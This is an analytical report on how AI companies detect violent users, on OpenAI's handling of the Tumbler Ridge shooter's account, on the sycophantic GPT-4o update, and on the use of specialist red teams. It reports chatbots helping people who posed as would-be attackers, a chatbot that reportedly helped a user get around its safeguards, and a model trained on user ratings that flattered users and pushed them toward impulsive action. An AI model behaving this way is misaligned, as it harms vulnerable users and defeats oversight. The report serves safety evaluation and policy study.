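| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Questions about places, weapons or security |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, at the expense of work and friends | The subject, but not the lost job |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as the heir of earlier attackers | Admiring questions about those attackers |
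| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, to test one's own ability | Usually nothing |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity connected with the target | A sudden rise in messages, if the user keeps to one account |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | The intention itself, if the user confides in the chatbot |
| Last resort | A belief that violence is the only option left and can't wait | Despair, or talk of a deadline |
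| Direct threat | A threat to the target or the police | A request for help with the wording |

There is little evidence that these signs predict violence. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which Meloy co-wrote, cites several studies in which four of the behaviors (pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort) clearly distinguished attackers from other people who had worried the authorities. A more skeptical systematic review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found six studies that compared TRAP-18 ratings with what people did, and all six used cases whose outcome was already known.

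In one of the six studies, Meloy and a colleague compared attackers who succeeded with attackers who were stopped. Five items differed significantly between the groups, but two of those were more common among those who were stopped. Both groups had meant to attack, so we can learn little from comparing them about who will. In another study, seven items were more common among attackers and two were more common among non-attackers.

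Retrospective studies also make a checklist look more accurate than it is. Reporters dig through the life of a man who bombed a building, but not that of a man who thought about it and calmed down, so public sources contain more warning signs for the first man even if the two behaved alike. A forward-looking study would be better but is hard to do. Attacks are rare, and an assessor who expects one will try to prevent it, so a prevented attack looks the same as a false alarm. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) presents TRAP-18 as a way to decide which cases need attention first. The evidence supports that use better than it supports forecasting attacks.

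### Ten chatbots and an invented attacker

In December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Their scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and synagogue bombings.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a test of chatbots. In each conversation, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help, such as where to find a target or a weapon. The testers ran each combination twice and collected 720 answers, 72 from each chatbot. They recorded whether each answer gave usable help, refused it or tried to talk the user out of violence.

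| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of answers |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each helped in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 49 of 72 answers (68%) |

On average, the chatbots helped three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Only Claude discouraged it consistently, in 76% of its answers, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Character.AI's chatbot encouraged violence outright seven times.

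The Center's slogan that 8 in 10 chatbots helped plan violent attacks counts only those that helped in more than half of their answers. The other two weren't necessarily safe, since Claude, one of them, failed to refuse in 23 of 72 answers.

Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. Google pointed out that the model tested no longer powers Gemini. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" but said it had since updated its model, and Character.AI referred to its disclaimers. The results are now a year old.

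A threat assessor would probably object that the test included no harmless users. Many people ask where to buy a kitchen knife, or ask for a map of a school where they have a job interview. A chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing every such question, without recognizing that anyone was dangerous. My AI, one of the two best performers, told a tester who asked about guns that it could not give information about buying them. It might have given a farmer the same answer. In one refusal, Claude, the other top performer, listed the user's earlier questions about revenge and school attacks and said that the sequence was concerning. Claude's answer is much closer to what an assessor does. To measure that skill, the testers could have asked the same final questions after two innocent messages and compared the refusals.

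The test was also only four messages long, so it can't show whether a chatbot would detect a user's gradual turn toward violence. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025.

The Center is a campaign group, but specialists in extremism have begun to publish their own tests. Tech Against Terrorism reported in October 2026 that three in five models failed its terrorism test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 mosque murders in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots on what happens when a user brings them a grievance. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, says almost nobody else measures this risk.

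### The account that OpenAI closed

All these tests grade the chatbot's reply, but the main issue in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, was what the company did after it noticed a user.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, explained that software had flagged the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers decided that she had broken the rules, but they did not refer her to the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

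Accounts of that decision differ. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. It alleges, in a claim no court has tested, that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026, summarizing reporting by The Guardian).

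After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Seek Your Sounds reported that, according to the provincial government, OpenAI representatives met its officials at a previously planned meeting the day after the attack and didn't mention the account.

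In April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

The software and the reviewers both detected her, so this case doesn't fit the usual argument for specialists, that they see what insiders miss. The weak point seems to have been the rule the reviewers applied, which required evidence of a credible and imminent plan. A threat assessor would not expect a user to type out the target, the weapon and the date. The assessor would ask which warning behaviors were present and whether they were increasing, and could treat a case as serious without believing that an attack was imminent.

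In December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals count in the chatbot's favor, but a threat assessor might also see them as a warning sign, because someone who makes 1,800 requests that a chatbot refuses may well be fixated. It isn't clear how many of those requests came before the ban, so we can't tell from the total what the reviewers should have concluded in June 2025.

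Outsiders can't yet settle the question, because few of them have read the chats. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), a Mother Jones journalist obtained some and found that ChatGPT had helped the attacker get around its safeguards. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history and is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. But a federal judge has refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, so independent assessors may soon be able to examine them.

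### Looser rules for calling the police

The best evidence that specialists would have made a difference comes from O'Leary's letter. O'Leary writes that OpenAI worked with experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement "several months ago" to refine its criteria for a referral. The company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before making a referral, and mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

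OpenAI reached the opposite decision about the same account after consulting specialists. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because by then OpenAI knew what the user had done and had strong reason to say it would act differently.

The letter is dated February 26. If OpenAI had adopted the new criteria "several months" before that, they were probably in force before the attack, and someone could have applied them to accounts the company had already banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention any such review. An assessor would probably suggest one, since threat assessment teams normally reopen old cases when they learn something new.

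OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its detection software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, including patterns over time, much as fraud investigators do. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", which sounds like structured professional judgment, though OpenAI has not published the criteria. The document lists psychologists, psychiatrists, and experts on civil liberties and law enforcement among OpenAI's advisers, but doesn't name any of them or mention threat assessors as such.

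Further changes followed in October. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will now give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a conversation in which a user is fixating on violence. OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

### A hundred attackers in a billion users

Hardly any users will ever attack anyone, so if AI companies simply reported more people, they would mostly be reporting people who pose no threat.

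Suppose a company has a billion users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack this year. Its software catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 other users. These numbers are invented and generous to the software.

True alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alarms = (1,000,000,000 − 100) × 1/10,000 ≈ 100,000

The software correctly leaves 99.99% of harmless users unflagged, but only about one in 1,100 of the users it flags is an attacker. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in every 11 million harmless users.

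That is why companies add a second stage, in which people review what the software has flagged. How much this helps depends on how well the reviewers can tell the two groups apart. The table compares two hypothetical teams, the second far better at this than the first. The first team would judge 80% of each group correctly, which would look impressive in a study of 50 attackers and 50 other people.

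| Who decides | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Software, then a team that keeps 80% of attackers and 20% of harmless people | 72 | 20,000 | 1 in 280 |
| Software, then a team that keeps 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless people | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

The first team shows why results like those for TRAP-18 don't transfer directly to a chatbot. Researchers tested TRAP-18 on groups in which attackers were common. Because attackers are rare among chatbot users, equally accurate assessments would produce mostly false alarms.

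A large AI company can easily afford the staff to do these reviews. If each review took 20 minutes, 100,000 reviews would take about 33,000 hours, or fewer than 20 people working full time for a year.

Other limits are harder to remove. The reviewers never see the ten attackers whom the software missed, and they will dismiss some of the 90 it caught. They may also make the same mistakes as the software, because they read the same words. A novelist's notes for a thriller can look like a plan to both. To do much better, a reviewer needs information that isn't in the chat, such as whether the user has a gun or her relatives are afraid of her. Threat assessors get such facts by talking to families, schools and the police. An AI company generally can't do this without revealing what the user wrote, so it may have to reveal it before knowing whether the danger justifies doing so.

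Referrals can still be worthwhile. If one person in 13 on a list is going to attack someone, it is reasonable to talk to all 13, but not to send armed police to raid each of their homes. Some of the other 12 may need help for other reasons. Meta told reporters that it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, and OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter is about the same annual rate. Both totals are far below 100,000, so the companies must be discarding nearly everything their software flags, or setting it to flag very little.

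The base rate also does little to excuse the decision on the Tumbler Ridge account. The figure of one in 1,100 applies to a user whom software has just flagged. Human reviewers had also examined this user's account, and her case had worried OpenAI's staff enough that about a dozen of them argued over it. Few accounts can reach that stage, and the share of dangerous people among them must be much higher, though nobody outside the company knows how high.

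### Privacy and its limits

OpenAI's original reason for a high threshold was that too many reports to the police would themselves cause harm. After the shooting, the company argued that a police visit to a user's home can be distressing. For someone in a mental health crisis, an unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous. The risk is greater for groups the police already watch more closely, including the marginalized young people whose posts they monitor.

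One partial solution is to respond more gently when the evidence is weak. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. These alerts would reach some families before the police needed to be involved, but they don't cover adult users, and they could backfire if the teenager is angry with the parent.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them, including those who are frightened by their own violent thoughts and want help. Therapists have the same problem, and usually explain at the start that they will keep a patient's secrets unless somebody is in serious danger. A chatbot company could state its rule just as plainly. But OpenAI argues in court that it doesn't have a therapist's special duty to warn the target of a serious threat, and Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that nobody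 has applied such a duty to an AI company. OpenAI has a fair argument, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer has only a transcript, but that is also a reason to have somebody trained in threat assessment read it.

A deeper objection is that an AI company decides for itself when to tell the police about a user. Police normally need legal authority to get a user's messages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. The company then made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative in three months. No judge reviews a referral beforehand, and the user may never learn of it. OpenAI replies that few employees can see flagged conversations, that they work under confidentiality rules, and that it consults civil liberties experts. Users can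 appeal against a ban, but an appeal against a referral would come after the police already had the information.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. A public rule would let legislators weigh privacy against safety instead of leaving the decision to a company that may be sued for reporting too little. It could also backfire if it penalized companies only for missing attackers, because they would protect themselves by reporting thousands of harmless people.

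Whoever sets the threshold will need to know what happens after a referral. OpenAI has not broken down its 200+ referrals by place or outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company's first report on the subject is due in early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many led them to someone who posed no threat, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

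## Expert warnings and two product decisions at OpenAI

In the Tumbler Ridge case, some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to call the police, and the company decided against it. Recruiting the right specialists may not help a company if their objections don't affect what it does. Two OpenAI product decisions are documented well enough to show what happened after people objected. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had made some testers uneasy, and in early 2026 it was preparing an erotic mode that its advisers opposed.

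Neither decision was mainly about misuse. The update did harm that no user had asked for, and an adult who wants an erotic conversation with a chatbot isn't necessarily harming anyone. But somebody would also have to weigh a fraud investigator's warning against a launch date.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them on several measures called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked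 beneficial by itself, but together they made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, not sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. In-house testers also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had not added a test for it to the release process. It gave the good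 test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

The A/B test results were less independent of the model's training than they looked, because the test measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model to earn. If the model had learned to flatter users, the flattery would tend to improve its results.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The longer account, published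 on May 2, described the release as "the wrong call".

In that account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to block launches over behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. This last promise matters most for specialists, since it would allow their objections to carry some weight without quantitative evidence. Outsiders will find it hard to check, because there is usually no public record of a release that a company holds back.

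### Who the testers were

An FXStreet (2025) headline said that OpenAI had "ignored experts". These experts were testers, "experienced model designers" who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, very well. Their expertise was in ChatGPT, although readers could easily take the headline to mean that the company had overruled psychologists. OpenAI's account mentions no psychiatrist or crisis worker who tried the update before its release.

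The case shows that insiders can sense a problem without being able to name it. A specialist might have helped them name it. A psychiatrist who heard that the model felt off could have written a conversation in which a man gradually explains that his colleagues are hiding messages to him in their emails. Running it fifty times each on the old and new versions would have shown how often each version agreed with him. The managers could then have compared the two rates with the A/B test results.

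OpenAI had a reasonable worry about blocking releases based on testers' impressions. Suppose, for illustration, that it prepares 100 updates, ten of them harmful, and that its testers feel uneasy about eight of the harmful ones and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. If it blocked every update that made them uneasy, it would stop eight harmful updates but also hold back 27 harmless ones, some of which might contain improvements that users need, including safety improvements. OpenAI hasn't revealed how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

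But short of blocking the update, the company could have delayed the launch for a week and asked the testers to find the conversations that had bothered them. It could also start recording every such impression before each launch and later check which testers were right.

### A psychiatrist's prediction

In August 2023, 20 months before the update, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned of a related danger. In an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought the cause might be cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two conflicting beliefs, because a chatbot's user feels that there is a person at the other end but knows that there isn't. Østergaard had no verified cases, so he illustrated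 the idea with imagined ones. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes his original concern as a "gut feeling" that came from trying the chatbots himself.

His starting point was therefore similar to that of OpenAI's testers, but he knew what delusions look like and could specify who was at risk and of what. However, he had no access to unreleased models and no say in any launch.

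Many cases have since appeared. Users, and especially their relatives, have written to Østergaard about delusions that seemed to involve a chatbot. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The journal article *Chatbots and delusions* describes the 2023 concern as speculation that later reports have substantiated.

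Press reports can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so about 25,000 of every 100 million chatbot users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would talk to a chatbot about what they were experiencing. Transcripts are more informative than case counts because they can show a chatbot endorsing a false belief and adding to it.

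*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, describes one such exchange. The patient used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot reinterpreted his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening enhanced by AI, and this idea became a large part of his delusions. The drugs may well have started the episode, so it is uncertain how much the chatbot contributed.

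Østergaard's own group has looked for cases more systematically by screening the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. It found 38 patients, about one in 1,400, whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, according to Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*. The true number is probably higher, since staff don't ask every patient about chatbots or write down every answer. Mentions of the problem in the records have increased over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. The group also found patients who seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and because Østergaard proposed the hypothesis, someone else should ideally repeat the work.

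Experiments with invented patients support one part of the argument. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, reports on a *JAMA Psychiatry* study that found popular chatbots tend to respond badly to messages containing signs of psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes another test, in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced these thoughts to varying degrees, and more readily when the user only hinted at them. But the other six articles on "AI psychosis" that the review covers were conceptual and had no test results.

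Østergaard now puts more emphasis on a different cause. He argues that optimizing chatbots on user feedback has taught them to confirm and praise whatever people tell them, while someone developing a delusion needs guidance back to reality. The GPT-4o update is a good example of this, and cognitive dissonance has little to do with it. His prediction therefore looks right about the danger and who is most exposed to it, but less certain about the cause. He says he is personally "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

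The editorial does not meet the standard for a full case because Østergaard had not found a failure in any particular system. It is also only one successful warning, and nobody has counted the psychiatrists' warnings about new technology that did not come true. Still, anyone at an AI company could have read it in 2023 and written a test based on it. OpenAI conceded after the update that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

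### The council and the erotic mode

OpenAI had been considering sexual content since at least 2024. Joanne Jang, who helped write the first Model Spec, told NPR that the company wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they didn't break the law or violate anyone's rights (Michigan Public, 2024). She ruled out deepfakes entirely.

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight researchers and clinicians to advise it on healthy interactions with AI. Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

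OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and every member opposed it. They argued that AI-written erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, based on the same reporting, mentions only a unanimous warning. A formal vote would have made little difference, since OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

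The argument about minors was the easier one to check. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction software took about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that means:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

Not all 12 million would have looked for erotica, but if one in ten had, 1.2 million children would have found it. OpenAI replied that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof. This is true, but it doesn't settle how many errors are acceptable. A stricter setting would miss fewer minors but make more adults prove their age. Even a 1% error rate would leave a million minors with access.

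The argument about dependence is harder to assess because there is little direct evidence on whether sexual conversations create more attachment than affectionate ones, which ChatGPT already allowed. But OpenAI's staff had similar worries, including compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material, and users who might give up real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of rape or child abuse. It planned to offer only text at first.

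When OpenAI introduced the council, reporters pointed out that it had no suicide-prevention specialist. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) now lists only six members, without explaining the change, and none of their biographies mentions suicide prevention. The member with the closest expertise is David Mohr, a professor who studies how technology can help prevent and treat depression and anxiety. The member who warned of a suicide coach evidently saw the risk without being a specialist, but a specialist might have known which signs to look for in the chats of people who had died, and used them to turn the warning into a test.

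Altman defended the plan on principle, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the rules to those for R-rated films, Fortune (2025) reported. The plan would give adults more freedom, protect minors, and treat people in a mental health crisis differently. His argument is serious because erotic writing is legal in many countries, and people who can't get it from ChatGPT can go to companion apps whose safeguards may be worse. A council chosen for its knowledge of harm may also give too little weight to the pleasure of millions of adults who would not be harmed.

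OpenAI had a financial motive too. An expert on dating chatbots told the Associated Press that OpenAI wasn't earning much from subscriptions and that erotica would bring it "quick money" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also suggested the feature would help growth and revenue. Even if a company believes in adults' freedom, wanting their money gives it a reason to discount its advisers' objections.

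The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying that other products came first. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company now wanted research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the existing restrictions remained in place. That still appears to be the case in December 2026.

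The council got the outcome it wanted, but it's doubtful how much its warning contributed. The warning alone didn't stop the work in January. By late March, any of several things might have been enough to stop it: the objections had become public, investors were uneasy, the age software was still making mistakes, and OpenAI was cutting other projects, including its video app Sora.

### Four ways to engage a specialist

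The people who raised concerns in these cases had different relationships with OpenAI. A company can hire a specialist as an employee, pay an outsider to test or train a model, appoint an advisory council, or work with an independent research partner. The table shows what each arrangement usually allows, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Access to the product | Power to stop a release | Freedom to publish | Conflict of interest |
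|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The most, including unreleased versions and internal data | Only what managers delegate | Very little | Salary and career depend on the company |
| Paid tester | Whatever the task requires, sometimes before release | None | Set by contract, often limited | A fee and the hope of more work |
| Advisory council | Briefings and meetings with staff | None | Depends on the terms of appointment | Prestige, access and any payment |
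| Independent partner | Data and tools that the company agrees to share | None | Usually good, if agreed in advance | Needs the company's cooperation for further research |

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, had the first kind of relationship. TechRadar reported that OpenAI dismissed her soon after she raised concerns about the erotic mode. The company says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cites an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees considering an objection will notice the order of events. Employees can also gain influence when a company reorganizes. In July 2026, The Next Web reported on a restructuring at OpenAI that was supposed to give safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions, although the head of safety left in the process.

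Paid outsiders risk less because they have other jobs. Nathan Walker, an expert on human rights, education and First Amendment law, consulted for OpenAI from April 2024 to July 2025, helping to make its models safer and more accurate. He disclosed the paid work to Rutgers University's conflict-of-interest office, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI*. Disclosure lets others take the fee into account but gives the consultant no say in what the company does with his advice.

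Outside experts can change a model considerably when the company wants their help. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI did this evaluation itself, but a lab at MIT also found that the new model handled simulated mental health crises much better, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

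The advisory council had high standing but little power. OpenAI said from the start that it would "remain responsible" for its own decisions, and its page on the council doesn't mention whether it pays the members. Individual members influenced the parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to word messages to worried parents, but OpenAI had already decided to build these controls and wanted to do it well. By contrast, the council objected to the erotic mode as a whole, and the public learned of that objection from a newspaper.

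The same MIT lab had earlier worked with OpenAI as an independent partner. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the project began in 2024, when outside testers of a new voice mode thanked the chatbot and told it "I'll miss you" at the end. OpenAI's safety researchers and the MIT team then surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Using voice made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, though people who were already unhappy may have used it more.

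The partners published these results in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update. The safety researchers also had the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Being free to publish helped them inform people outside the company, but it didn't persuade the people who could change the product. OpenAI adopted break suggestions only months later, after reports of severe harm to users.

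A group with no relationship to the company has even more freedom. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). But such a group normally has to wait until the product is out.

None of the four arrangements gives advisers a veto, and there is a fair case against granting one. Advisers would be blamed for a harmful release but not for delaying a useful one, so they would tend to block too much. A company could instead agree with its specialists in advance on what would justify a delay. For the erotic mode, OpenAI and the council could have set a limit in October on the share of minors that the age software could miss. In January they could have compared that limit with the 12% figure, and if the figure was too high and OpenAI still wanted to go ahead, it would have had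 to explain in writing why it was overriding the limit.

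## Specialists compared with machine-learning red teamers

Before a company lets specialists delay a product, it will want evidence that they notice problems its own testers miss. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing what specialists from any of the seven professions and ML red teamers find when given the same task. One obstacle, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, is that testers haven't agreed on what it means to "break" a model or what counts as a failure. A security tester might record that a model complied with a request on the fortieth attempt, while a social worker might record a polite answer that a frightened teenager would misread. Counting their findings wouldn't show which tester had done better.

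The evidence that does exist comes from companies' accounts of their own testing and from a few studies that compared people on narrower tasks.

### A hundred products at Microsoft

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on over 100 products, completed by October 2024. As the number of products grew, testing by hand alone became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free program that can write variations on a test, run them and score the answers. PyRIT helped the team find serious faults sooner and cover more types of risk.

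Automation also helps with repetition. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as one for a secretary talking to a boss, and sent each prompt 50 times. People then labeled the pictures by hand.

AI models were good at judging simple matters, such as whether an answer contained hate speech or explicit sexual content. They were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team brought in subject experts because neither its own staff nor a model could tell how dangerous an answer was. These findings date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that they can probably judge more subjects now.

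Microsoft did the safety training of its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet their refusals carried over to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch better than the team expected. A company may therefore not need a separate tester for every major language just to check that a model refuses. But somebody still has to decide what the model should refuse in other countries, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want people from different cultures to help with that.

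Bullwinkel and colleagues found emotional judgment the hardest to automate. Their testers played users who had lost someone, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. To help these testers, the team has been writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines give scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the harm each might cause. Experts don't need to hold every conversation themselves, because red teamers can use the guidelines. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with a chatbot, but they don't report testing a model at that task.

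Two other operations show what technical testers do well and where they might want help. In one, the team found an outdated component in a video-processing product that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. A youth worker or a crowd psychologist would not have looked for it. In the other, the team connected a language model to speech software and showed that someone could automate a phone scam from end to end. Their account doesn't mention a fraud investigator, who could have told them which victims would pay and where the scammer would have trouble collecting the money.

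The Microsoft account is valuable because it covers many products, but it is one team's description of its own work. No second team with different training tested the same products.

Even two groups of technical testers can have different blind spots. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues that cybersecurity and AI red teams should work together, draws on a review of published red-teaming work. In that review, no cybersecurity team had attacked an AI component. All the AI teams had, but none reported some routine stages of a security test, such as scanning the system for weak points beforehand. Published papers are an imperfect record of what teams do, but if security testers and AI testers overlook each other's subject, both could easily overlook a fraud investigator's subject too.

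In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend that technical teams look for faults in the model while specialists assess what would happen in the real world. They add that most employees who do red teaming know little about law, history, language or culture. Their recommendation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

### Outside experts at OpenAI and Anthropic

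OpenAI has hired outside testers for its major models since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give several examples of red teaming in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testers found that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Testers of DALL-E found a type of request that got sexual images past its defenses, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before release. Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

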